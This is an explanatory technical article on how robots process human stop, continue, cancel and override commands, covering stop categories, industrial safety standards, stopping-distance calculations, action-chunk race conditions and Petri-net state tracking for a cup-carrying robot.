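# Suspend, resume and restart commands for robots: how human stop and override requests are handled during a task

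## What the commands mean and which parts of the robot must respond

Suspend, resume, restart, cancel and override commands are instructions that a person gives a robot about an action already under way. People who share a room with a robot use them when they see its arm heading the wrong way, change their minds, or need a moment to move a chair. Unlike ordinary task commands, they often arrive while the robot is moving, so the robot must do more than understand the words. Its motors have to bring a moving mass to rest, and its controller has to keep enough information about the interrupted action to carry out a later "continue" command.

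Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is carrying a full cup to a blue table. Halfway across the room, its user says "stop". A few seconds later, the user says either "continue" or "take it to the green table".

Doubleday, Trott and Feldman (2016) worked through much the same case with a simulated robot in *Processing Natural Language About Ongoing Actions*. They sent it towards a blue box, then told it to stop moving, continue moving, or dash to a green box instead. Much of the vocabulary here comes from that work.

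### The five commands

Suspending an action stops it but keeps its goal and progress so that it can continue later. Resuming continues a suspended action towards the same goal. Restarting begins motion again from the start of the action or from a saved point, possibly with a new goal or path. Cancelling an action ends it and gives up its goal. An override is a human request that replaces the robot's current goal or takes direct control of the robot.

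| Command | Motion | Goal | Progress | The cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Stops | Kept | Kept | The robot halts mid-room, with the blue table still its destination |
| Resume | Begins again | Same | Carries on from the halt | The robot finishes the trip to the blue table |
| Restart | Begins again | Same or new | Goes back to the start or a saved point | The robot begins the carrying action afresh, perhaps on a new path |
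| Cancel | Stops | Dropped | No longer in use | The robot halts with the cup in its gripper and nowhere to take it |
| Override | Changes course, usually after a halt | Replaced, or left to the person in control | Kept where the new goal can use it | The green table becomes the destination, and the cup stays in the gripper |

An override can combine the suspend and restart commands. In Doubleday and colleagues' system, the new order first suspends the move to the blue box, then restarts it with a new target and speed. How much of the old task to keep is a separate question. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid service robot whose user changes the destination while it is walking. The software discards the part of the plan that no longer applies and keeps the progress that still does. With this approach, the cup robot would not go back and pick up the cup again.

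A person can also override the robot by grabbing its arm and guiding it by hand, in a mode built for that. This replaces the robot's goal, though the person never states a new one.

"Stop" can mean either suspend or cancel. Doubleday and colleagues treat "stop moving" as a suspend, which seems the right default, because the user can still cancel a suspended action, whereas a robot that has discarded its goal has to ask for it again. The meaning of "cancel" also varies. In the 2016 paper, a cancelled action is presumably one that hasn't started, while Chen and colleagues let simulated users cancel tasks in mid-execution. The broader sense is more useful for the cup, because cancelling the trip leaves a real object in the gripper, and some later action has to put it down.

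### Ordinary, emergency and protective stops

A user's spoken "stop" is an ordinary request. It has to pass through a microphone, speech recognition and the software that interprets the sentence before it can affect the motors. Emergency stops and protective stops exist so that stopping the robot doesn't depend on those steps.

An emergency stop is a stop function that a person triggers by hand to avert or reduce a hazard. On an industrial arm, the trigger is usually a red pushbutton. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* reserves the button for emergencies and warns against routine daily use. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of an earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard, adds that the function must override all others and that its effect must last until someone resets it by hand.

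A protective stop comes from a safeguard, such as a laser scanner that detects a person stepping in front of the arm. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine communication, reprints the definition from the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218, under which a protective stop "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart". It affects the task much as a suspend does, except that nobody requests it. ABB's *What is a safety stop or protective stop?* warns against using it for normal program stops because it adds wear to the arm. On the ABB robot, a protective stop cuts motor power at once, while Universal Robots keeps the power on. Engineers call this a difference in stop category.

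ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete industrial robot installations, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the standard requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and sets a default reliability level for each. The emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, while the protective stop must end those that the protective device is there to control. Spoken stops have no comparable assurance so far. Chen and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't establish a hard real-time guarantee, meaning a guaranteed upper limit on response time.

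Research papers do not always make this distinction. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot run by two copies of one model, where the first copy controls the robot's actions and the second handles user input. When the user asks for a stop, the second copy outputs a special halt marker, the first copy's action loop ends, and the robot is sent a final halt command. The paper calls this an "emergency stop". The feature is sensible, but it works only if the microphone, the model and the link to the robot all work, so by the industrial definition it is an ordinary request.

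ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard for robot manufacturers, excludes service robots that the public can reach and consumer products for the home, so it does not cover a robot that carries cups around a living room. The distinctions in the industrial definitions still help in designing such a robot, but they are not binding requirements for it.

### The layers between the request and the motors

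Robot software is usually layered, with slow, general decisions at the top and fast physical control at the bottom. Several recent designs call these layers System 2, System 1 and System 0, from the top down. The five-layer division is finer, and real products merge some of its layers.

The lowest level consists of the motor drives, which regulate the power to each joint, and the safety circuit, which can halt the drives without waiting for the software above. Humanoid's *KinetIQ* describes the company's control software, whose low-level control layer updates 1,000 times a second (1 kHz). Drives usually regulate their internal current even faster. A safety circuit reacts to events, so a reaction time describes it better than a cycle time. The cup's owner cares about how long the arm takes to come to rest, and Universal Robots lets installers set upper limits on both the time and the distance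 from the start of a stop to standstill. Standstill here means that measurements show the robot has stopped moving, not just that it has received an order to stop.

The motion controller sits above the drives. It receives target positions for the hand or body and calculates how each joint must move to reach them. Humanoid runs this layer at 50 Hz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the corresponding layer on a rival humanoid runs at 1 kHz.

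The skill comes next. It is a reusable behaviour, such as opening a drawer or setting down a cup. A neural network performs the skills in both companies' robots, running at 10 Hz in Humanoid's and 200 Hz in Figure's.

The task planner picks the skills and their order, for example driving to the table, finding a clear spot and then lowering the cup. Humanoid gives the planner's timescale as seconds to minutes. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a baseline system in which a language-model agent hands control to the skill network for a fixed period of 1 to 16 seconds at a time. It proposes replacing the fixed period with monitoring code that can end the run early.

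The last part is the language front end, which turns speech or text into a structured request. Doubleday and colleagues ran it as a separate process so that it could take in new sentences while the action side was still busy with an old one. In newer systems it may share a model with the planner. In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small one-armed mobile robot, similar in form to the cup robot, in which a speech recogniser passes text to a large vision-language model that writes the plan. When given a new instruction, the model writes a new sequence of actions, which replaces the rest of the old one. VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a secondary summary, puts the language layer of Figure's earlier 2025 model at about 7 to 9 Hz. This is how often the model processes the scene and instructions, and it excludes the time the user takes to finish the sentence and the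 software takes to transcribe it.

The last column of the table converts these rates to distances, assuming the cup moves at 0.25 metres per second. IBF Solutions gives that speed as the ceiling for the industrial "reduced speed" setting.

| Layer | Reported rate or interval | Cup travel between two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Motor drives (low-level control) | Humanoid: 1 kHz | 0.25 mm |
| Motion controller | Humanoid: 50 Hz; Figure: 1 kHz | 5 mm; 0.25 mm |
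| Skill | Humanoid: 10 Hz; Figure: 200 Hz | 25 mm; 1.25 mm |
| Task planner | *Tripwire* baseline: 1 to 16 s | 25 cm to 4 m |
| Language front end | VIPS, on the 2025 Helix: 7 to 9 Hz | About 3 cm |

The companies report these rates for their own products, and the distances leave out braking, but the differences between layers are large enough that these caveats hardly matter. A request that arrives just after a layer has updated waits nearly a full cycle before that layer can act on it. Nobody would notice this delay at the motion controller. But if the design makes the request wait for the planner's next update, the robot could carry the cup across the room to the blue table before the word "stop" had any effect.

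A stop request should not have to wait for the planner's next decision. On the physical robot that Chen and colleagues tested, stop and halt commands can preempt ongoing motion. The agent chooses the task, but the robot's own controller and the layer that connects the agent to the robot remain responsible for which commands are admissible. Chen and colleagues warn that a receipt for a command confirms only that the robot's software has handled it. Checking that the motion has actually stopped requires the robot's measured state.

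### Action chunks and race conditions

The neural network that performs the skill is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Most current VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, each time the network runs. According to *FutureRTC* (2026), chunks let a slow network control a robot that needs commands at a high rate.

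In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the network predicts ten actions, and the robot executes the first five before switching to a newly computed chunk and discarding the rest. The number of actions the robot executes before switching is the execution horizon. With the 50-millisecond control period used in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), five actions last a quarter of a second. Humanoid's chunks are longer, covering one to two seconds of movement executed at 30 to 50 actions a second. At the cup's speed, a two-second chunk covers half a metre.

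All of that travel is based on one observation of the scene. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the scene may have changed by the time the robot carries out the later actions. If "stop" comes a tenth of a second after the network began computing, the resulting chunk won't reflect that either. A shorter execution horizon helps, but *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) notes that a longer one can make motion smoother and means running the network less often, although it makes the robot slower to react to changes. A designer who needs both smooth motion and quick stops therefore wants a motion controller that can drop the rest of a chunk partway through.

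Even that may not be enough, because the next chunk may already be on its way. Humanoid computes it while the robot is still executing the previous one, to avoid visible pauses. Suppose "stop" and a new chunk reach the controller within a few milliseconds of each other. If the controller processes the chunk first, the stop clears it and the arm halts. If it processes the stop first and then accepts the chunk, the arm halts but then starts moving again with the cup.

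This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events the software processes first. Such faults are hard to find because the same sentence at the same spot in the room may work nineteen times and fail on the twentieth. They can arise between any two layers that run on separate clocks. Another example is a "stop" that arrives just as the cup touches the blue table, when the action may or may not still count as ongoing.

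### What the design must answer

The robot stops soon enough if the cup travels less than the distance to whatever it might hit. How far the cup travels after a stop request depends on the total delay across every layer the request passes through and on how quickly the arm and base brake.

Whether a robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing at the time. It can pause for a while with a level cup over bare floor, but not when it is halfway through tipping the cup or holding it over someone's lap. *CIRRA* (2026) therefore labels each of its robot's skills by whether it can halt at any time, only at certain points, or not at all.

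A stopped robot should also stay stopped until someone intends it to move. For emergency stops, iTeh Standards lists the rule that a reset may only permit a restart and must never cause one. Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition of the industrial standard requires a safety-rated start or restart interlock, which the 2011 edition did not explicitly require. The cup robot needs an equivalent for ordinary spoken stops, so that it doesn't start moving again because an action chunk arrives late, the planner still lists the blue table as unfinished, or the user says "continue" to someone else in the room.

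## Bringing a moving robot to rest

Once a stop command reaches the motors, the arm and base still have to slow to a stop. A powered motor can brake by pushing against the motion and then hold the arm in place. Without power, friction, gravity and mechanical brakes determine how the motion ends. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by when the power goes off.

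### Stop categories and drive functions

A category 0 stop removes motor power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine to a standstill, then removes their power. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on. A second standard defines matching safety functions for the electronic drives that feed the motors, and Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* pairs these functions with the three categories.

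| Stop category | Motor power | Drive function | Emergency stop may use it | The cup robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes | The motors go limp, and mechanical brakes catch the arm and wheels |
| 1 | On while braking, then off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes | The robot slows under control, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | Stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2), then safe operating stop (SOS) | No | The robot slows under control, and the motors hold the cup still |

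With safe torque off, the drive no longer supplies the motor with power to produce torque, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions*. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* gives the function's purpose as preventing an unintended start. Safe torque off doesn't brake a motor that is already turning, so the motor coasts. On a robot arm, gravity pulls on the coasting joints, so arms normally have brakes that clamp when the power is lost. Safe torque off also doesn't isolate the motor electrically, according to ManualsLib's *Safety Function STO*, a drive maker's manual. A technician who is about to touch the wiring needs a separate disconnector.

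Safe stop 1 suits heavy moving parts. *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* cites presses as the typical use and considers it the minimum for any load with large inertia. In the simple version that SEW-Eurodrive lists, a relay cuts the torque a fixed time after braking begins. If the braking fails, the motor can keep running until the timer expires and only then coast.

After a safe stop 2, the drive goes into a safe operating stop, in which the control loop keeps correcting the motor's position. This suits a spoken "stop" while the arm is holding a full cup, because the arm keeps the cup steady and can start moving again without powering up. Of the two protective stops compared earlier, ABB's corresponds to category 0 and Universal Robots' to category 2.

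An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. With the power off and the brakes closed, a machine stays at rest even if its electronics then fail, whereas a category 2 standstill lasts only as long as the drive keeps working. Cutting the power isn't always practical, though. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives the example of someone who must clear a fault or set up a machine while it runs, and says standard-setters defined the drive functions for such work.

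### What the 2025 standard and EU law require

ISO's 2025 standard for robot manufacturers has separate clauses for monitoring a standstill, limiting the stopping time and limiting the stopping distance. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the standard requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. One addition covers the normal stop, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that the robot should make this stop without accidentally releasing its load, and that the function should discourage people from using the emergency button for everyday stops. The standard does not fully cover the cup robot, because it leaves out homes and public places as well as the hazards of driving around when an arm sits on a mobile platform.

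The full standard is for sale only, but anyone can read the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the law on machinery that replaces a directive of 2006. Its stopping rules cover three cases:

- **Normal stop.** A control must bring the machine safely to a complete stop. It has priority over the start controls, and the energy supply to the actuators must go off once the machine has stopped. A category 1 stop fits this description.
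- **Operational stop.** Where the work requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. This is the job of a safe operating stop.
- **Emergency stop.** The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It is a backup to other safeguards and can't replace them. As in the emergency-stop standard, the command lasts until someone deliberately releases it.

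Under other clauses that matter just as much for the cup, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, and no object it holds may fall. Both rules also apply when the power or network connection fails, so a gripper that opens when it loses power would be a poor choice. A stopped part must also not drift in a way that creates a risk.

These three stopping rules don't apply to a machine's travel across the floor. Instead, the Regulation requires a self-propelled machine to slow down, stop and stay put safely at every load, speed and slope its maker allows. An autonomous machine must work inside an enclosed zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or both. The cup robot's arm and wheels therefore come under different provisions, although one "stop" has to halt them together. A home version might fall outside the Regulation,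 which excludes household appliances that certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment already cover.

### How far the robot travels

The distance a robot needs to stop has two parts. During the delay *t* between the request and the start of braking, the robot keeps moving at speed *v* and covers a distance of *v·t*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Braking takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The total is:

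*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that slows at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 m to brake, however long the delay before braking starts. If braking starts 0.1 seconds after the request, the robot travels 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. If slower software delays braking until 2 seconds after the request, the robot travels 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 m, more than six times as far.

At the 0.25 m/s of the earlier examples, braking takes less than 2 cm, and the two totals are about 4 cm and 52 cm. A shorter delay would help such a slow robot far more than better brakes would. Speed matters more when the delay is short, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance but only doubles the distance travelled during the delay. A robot carrying a full cup may need to brake gently, which lengthens the stopping distance. At 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the robot moving at 1 m/s needs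 a metre to brake.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay at each stage of a real stop. The Siemens team had a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, move cubes between two stations in a cell with one open side. A light curtain guarded that side, and a safety controller sent the stop command to the robot by radio.

| Stage | Time |
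|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at up to 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to rest | 300–1,000 ms |

Everything before the last line adds up to 65 to 120 ms, close to the short delay in the example above. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole sequence at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to assume the typical radio delay. With the full 192 ms, after which the robot treats the link as lost and stops by itself, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

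The stopping time matters because a person may be walking towards the robot while it stops. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and requires enough distance for the machine to stop before the person reaches it. At that speed, a person covers 1.76 m in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 m cell. The gap closes faster if the humanoid is also walking towards the curtain, so the team limited its speed and the points it could walk to.

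### Why the safety circuit leaves out the planner

A stop circuit must work even when the rest of the robot has failed. Engineers rate its reliability as a performance level from a to e, with each level corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the stop from working when needed. It can lead to injury only if a stop is needed before someone finds the fault.

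Level d allows fewer than one such failure per million hours of operation, and level e fewer than one per ten million. At the limit of level d, a robot running continuously would fail this way about once every 114 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots would have nearly 90 such failures a year, so a maker that plans to sell that many has reason to aim for level e.

Siemens calculated the rate of dangerous failures for an ordinary emergency stop, and Ding and colleagues reproduce the figures. The button and its input account for 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller for 5.0, and the switches that cut the power for 1.45. Because a fault in any one of these parts defeats the stop, the rates add up to a total of about 7.35 per billion hours, which meets level e. The total is this low because either of two switches can cut the power alone, and the controller keeps testing them,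 catching at least 99% of dangerous faults.

If the stop signal also had to pass through a task planner that freezes once a month, the planner alone would add about 1.4 failures per thousand hours and make the whole chain nearly 200,000 times less reliable. Even a much better planner would cause most of the chain's failures. Its developers would also struggle to prove any failure rate, since they change the software often and can't test every situation it might meet. The safety circuit therefore runs from the button or sensor to the motor power without passing through the planner, which only receives a signal that a stop has happened.

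According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the older edition of the robot standard required performance level d and a redundant design known as category 3. The new edition no longer requires this design if the failure rate is low enough. "Category" here describes the circuit's structure and is unrelated to stop categories, though readers of robot manuals easily confuse the two. Lenze's *Understanding the Stop and EN954-Safety Categories / Generating an Emergency Stop* lists them as separate systems.

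An independent safety processor doesn't always need a separate box. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a robot computer whose safety processor has its own inputs and outputs, power supply and clocks, and is physically isolated from the main processors that run the AI models. This is NVIDIA's own account, and its claim that the component is "capable" of a high safety rating applies only to that component. The robot's maker still has to show that the complete stop chain, including the brakes, reaches the required level.

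### Always keeping a way to stop

A stopping distance of 0.35 m is safe only if the robot has at least 0.35 m of free space in which to stop. A motion planner, unlike the safety circuit, can ensure this by allowing only movements from which the robot could still stop in time.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a check of this kind, which they call a safety shield, for arms whose controller learns by trial and error. At each control step, the shield takes the short movement the controller has chosen and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop. The braking follows the same path as the intended movement, so the arm doesn't enter space that the shield hasn't checked.

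The shield then calculates everywhere a person could move during that time and tests whether any part of the body could meet any part of the arm. It represents both as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because overlaps between capsules are quick to compute. If there is no overlap, the arm makes the short movement and keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve. If there is an overlap, the arm instead carries out the braking manoeuvre from the previous step, which has already passed the test.

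The proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Each later step either leads to a position with a verified braking manoeuvre or uses the one verified earlier. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, whatever the learned controller outputs.

Suppose, as in the last example, that the robot moves at 1 m/s, its next movement lasts 0.1 seconds, and braking takes another 0.5 seconds. The robot covers 0.35 m in that time, and a person walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m. The shield would allow the movement only if the gap between them were larger than 1.31 m. In a small kitchen, the robot would have to move much more slowly to do its work.

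*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the method always treats a fully stopped arm as safe. Someone can still walk into the arm, but the arm shouldn't hit them. This guarantee depends on the method's model, and it fails if the sensors miss a person, if someone moves faster than the model assumes, or if worn brakes need more distance to stop the arm. The ISO standard for robot manufacturers has a compulsory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

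The reserve manoeuvre is also useful when the user says "stop" and nobody is in the way. The motion controller already has a checked braking path, so it can begin braking at the next step without waiting for a new plan.

### Discarding buffered movements

If a robot runs on action chunks, a stop command must also cancel any movements still queued in the controller. Suppose a chunk contains 16 movements and the controller executes 20 per second. If the command only stops the neural network from producing more chunks, the arm can keep moving for up to 16/20 = 0.8 seconds.

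At 0.25 m/s the cup travels another 20 cm. At 1 m/s the queue adds 0.8 m to the 0.35 m calculated above, for a total of 1.15 m. Although the network responds to the command, most of the stopping distance comes from movements it generated before the user spoke.

The motion controller should therefore discard the queue as soon as the stop arrives and replace it with a braking movement calculated from the arm's measured position and speed. If the controller only empties the queue, some arms may jerk to a halt at the last target, which could spill a full cup. The controller also has to reject any chunk that the network was still computing when the stop arrived, which is the race condition described earlier.

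An emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so the motion ends whatever the queue contains. But if the queue stays in memory, the arm could carry out the remaining movements when power returns, starting from wherever it has sagged or been pushed. The software should discard the queue after every kind of stop, including those it did not perform itself.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

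A Category 0 stop is safe only if the machine is harmless without power. A two-legged robot is not, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint in July 2026, that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

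A stop with the power on can also topple a humanoid. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard may push the robot further than its balance software can correct. With both feet on the floor, the robot can slow down quickly, but if the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Anyone calculating a safe distance must therefore use the slower case.

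Makers have tried several ways to reduce the danger of a falling robot. Neura Robotics told the Journal that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate's robot has a wheeled base instead of legs, and the weight of the battery and electronics in the base keeps it upright. Agility's robots work behind a plastic barrier in a car-parts factory. Of these approaches, only the wheeled base removes the danger, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

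The Siemens team kept its humanoid powered and had it stop in a balanced stand. To test what happens when the stop signal can't get through, the team broke the link between controller and robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials and never fell. This is encouraging, but twelve successes are still compatible with a true fall rate of about one in five, whereas the performance levels are defined in failures per million hours.

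Ding and colleagues could calculate failure rates for equipment such as the light curtain and the safety controller, but they had no failure rate for the robot's balance software, which runs on an ordinary computer. They tentatively compare the balanced stand to a category 1 stop. The motors must stay on to hold the robot up, so the stand looks closer to a category 2 stop, which isn't allowed as an emergency stop. If so, a humanoid that stands still when someone presses the emergency stop button doesn't yet have an emergency stop in the usual sense. If the robot cuts its power instead, it may fall on that person.

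ISO is writing a standard for this case, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. The project won approval in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, which puts publication at about May 2028. The Journal's report in July still gave mid-2028 for publication.

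China may have its own rules by then. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline that sets 2028 as the target, includes safety among its subjects, and is open for comment until 23 September 2026. More standards won't help much if designers ignore them, and *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that research has been slow to adopt the key existing ones.

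## How a controller records the state of an action

A robot that has stopped and emptied its movement queue can resume its task only if its controller still has a record of the task. The record has to show whether the action has started, whether it is running or suspended, and where the robot was going. The simplest record is a single variable with a value such as "moving" or "paused". This becomes unreliable when several parts of the software can change the variable. For example, if the language front end sets it to "paused" just as the navigation software sets it to "arrived", one of the two values is lost.

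Doubleday and colleagues put an executable model of the action, called an X-net, between the language software and the motion. An X-net is a diagram of the stages an action can go through, with rules for moving between them. It runs while the robot carries out the action. A user's request changes the diagram, and changes in the diagram send commands to the robot.

### From a sentence to a structured request

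The 2016 system has a language side and an action side. On the language side, a parser works out what the user's sentence means, using a grammar that maps phrases to descriptions of events. A second program picks out the details that matter for the robot's task and writes them into an Action Specification, or ActSpec. For "take it to the green table", the ActSpec might list the sentence type as a command, the action as a move, and the destination as the green table. The language side sends the ActSpec to the action side as JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read.

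On the action side, a program called the Problem Solver unpacks the ActSpec. It uses a world model, a stored description of the robot's surroundings, to work out how to do the task. Both sides share the same ActSpec templates and vocabulary of concepts, so the action side never has to interpret English.

The Problem Solver runs two threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer carries out side by side. One thread monitors a queue of incoming requests, while the other works with the X-net. Each time the X-net takes a step, the Problem Solver can check the queue. If it finds a new request about the ongoing action, it translates the request into a change in the X-net. If the action hasn't started or has already finished, the Problem Solver may start a new X-net or do nothing.

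### Petri nets

An X-net is an extended version of a diagram called a Petri net. In the tutorial *Petri Nets*, which the 2016 paper cites, Murata recommends Petri nets for systems in which several processes run at once without a common clock. A robot whose user can speak at any time is such a system.

A Petri net contains places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars. A place usually stands for a condition, such as "the robot is moving", and a transition stands for an event, such as "the movement pauses". Arrows called arcs connect places to transitions and transitions to places. Places can hold tokens, drawn as dots. The marking is the number of tokens in each place, and it describes the complete state of the net.

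Let *M(p)* be the number of tokens in place *p*. The weight *W(p,t)* is the number of tokens that transition *t* takes from *p*, and *W(t,p)* is the number it adds to *p*. Where there is no arc, the weight is zero. A transition is enabled, meaning that it may fire, when every one of its input places holds enough tokens:

*M(p) ≥ W(p,t)*

When it fires, the number of tokens in each place changes to:

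*M′(p) = M(p) − W(p,t) + W(t,p)*

Suppose a transition for pausing a movement takes one token from a place called Ongoing and one from a place called Suspend, then adds one to a place called Suspended. If Ongoing and Suspend each hold one token, the transition is enabled. After it fires, Ongoing and Suspend each have 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 tokens, and Suspended has 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If Ongoing were empty, meaning there was no movement to pause, the transition couldn't fire.

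Weights above 1 are useful for counting. A two-armed robot that needs both hands to lift a tray could have a place with one token for each free hand and an arc of weight 2 to the lifting transition. If one hand held a cup, the place would contain only one token and the robot couldn't start the lift. The examples below need only weights of 1.

Two transitions may need the same token. Under the basic rule, either can fire first, and the one that does takes the token and disables the other. *SkiNet-Sim*, a tool for checking robot controllers, lets the designer give one transition priority over another (Pelletier and Godary, 2026). A designer could use this to give pausing a movement priority over finishing it when both are possible.

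### Tracing "stop", "continue" and a redirection

The 2016 robot runs on a Move X-net. The Problem Solver passes on requests by adding tokens to the net's four input places, Enabled, Suspend, Resume and Restart. It follows the state of the action by watching the four output places, Ready, Ongoing, Suspended and Done. A token in Suspend means that someone has asked for a pause, while a token in Suspended means that the net has recorded one.

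A trip begins when the Problem Solver puts a token in Enabled. The token moves on to Ready, and from there the following transitions apply:

| Transition | Takes one token from each of | Adds one token to | Instruction to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready | Ongoing | None yet |
| SuspendT | Ongoing, Suspend | Suspended | Stop moving |
| ResumeT | Suspended, Resume | Ongoing | Continue towards the current goal |
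| RestartT | Suspended, Restart | Ready | Move along the new path at the new speed |
| Finish | Ongoing, Arrived | Done | None |

An extra place, Arrived, gets a token when the simulator detects that the robot has reached its destination. Start also puts a token into a loop between two other places, Moving and Moved. The loop's Move transition sends the movement command to the simulator, and its Wait transition returns the token for another pass. The loop keeps the net taking steps during a long trip, so the Problem Solver can keep checking its queue.

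The next table follows the cup robot through a stop, a continue and a redirection, leaving out the loop. Each row lists every place from the first table that holds a token after the event.

| Event | Places with a token | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| The trip is under way | Ongoing | Heading for the blue table |
| The user says "stop" | Ongoing, Suspend | Still moving |
| SuspendT fires | Suspended | Told to stop |
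| The user says "continue" | Suspended, Resume | At rest |
| ResumeT fires | Ongoing | Heading for the blue table |
| The user says "take it to the green table" | Ongoing, Suspend, Restart | Still moving |
| SuspendT fires | Suspended, Restart | Told to stop |
| RestartT fires | Ready | Told to head for the green table |
| Start fires | Ongoing | Heading for the green table |
| The robot arrives | Ongoing, Arrived | At the green table |
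| Finish fires | Done | At the green table |

For the redirection, the Problem Solver puts tokens in Suspend and Restart at the same time. RestartT can't fire first, because Suspended is still empty. The arcs alone put the two steps in the right order, so the programmer needs no separate code for interrupting a trip.

The net also prevents contradictory records. Each transition in the first table removes one token from the group Ready, Ongoing, Suspended and Done and puts one back, so the group holds exactly one token once the trip has begun. The action can't be both ongoing and suspended, whatever order the requests come in, unless other software adds a second token to Enabled. With separate "moving" and "paused" flags, a programmer would have to check for that contradiction everywhere the software changes a flag.

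A restart passes through Start again, which adds another token to the loop. A net of this kind therefore has to remove the old token when the action suspends, or two copies of the loop would run after the first redirection.

### The rest of the record

A token in Suspended shows only that the trip has paused. The 2016 system stores the destination, such as the blue table, and the speed in a separate data object that the X-net shares with the simulator interface. A redirection overwrites the destination, but a suspend leaves it unchanged, so "continue" sends the robot towards the same goal.

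The timing of that overwrite matters on a physical robot, which takes time to stop. As Doubleday and colleagues describe it, the Problem Solver calculates the path to the new target when the request comes in, while the robot is still moving. The robot stops further on, so the path starts in the wrong place. It would be better to store only the new destination at first and calculate the path once the robot has stopped.

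The Move X-net contains nothing about the cup. To resume carrying it, a robot needs a record that its gripper is closed around something and that the cup must stay upright. X-nets can contain smaller X-nets, so a net for the whole task could combine separate nets for grasping, moving and putting down. Each could try to recover from its own errors and pass any it couldn't fix to the level above.

### The origin in verb aspect

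The stages in an X-net come from the study of grammar. "The robot is about to carry the cup", "the robot is carrying the cup" and "the robot has carried the cup" describe the same action at different stages, a distinction linguists call aspect. Srini Narayanan used X-nets to model aspect in his 1997 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. His work is part of a theory that people understand a sentence partly by simulating the action it describes. Doubleday and colleagues took some of the common stages from his later work and connected them to a robot.

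The marking that controls the robot can also help it answer questions. If the user asks "are you still moving?", the software can look for a token in Ongoing. Verbs can also set parameters such as speed. The 2016 robot moves slowly when told to "amble", at normal speed for "move", and fast for "dash".

### Evidence for the design

The evidence is a demonstration with a simulated robot in MORSE, an open-source simulator. It shows that one small net can handle stopping, continuing and redirection, and that requests can come in while the robot is moving. Doubleday and colleagues say that the system processes new requests after a short delay and that the net handles race conditions simply, but they report no delay measurements, failure rates or tests of race conditions.

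Wait was meant to pause for a set time on each pass through the loop, but the Petri net software didn't yet support this, so Wait fired immediately and the loop used processing power unnecessarily. A timed wait would fix that but make the system less responsive. If nothing else in the net fired during a wait of 0.2 seconds, a "stop" could sit in the queue for that long, and a cup moving at 0.25 m/s would travel another 5 cm.

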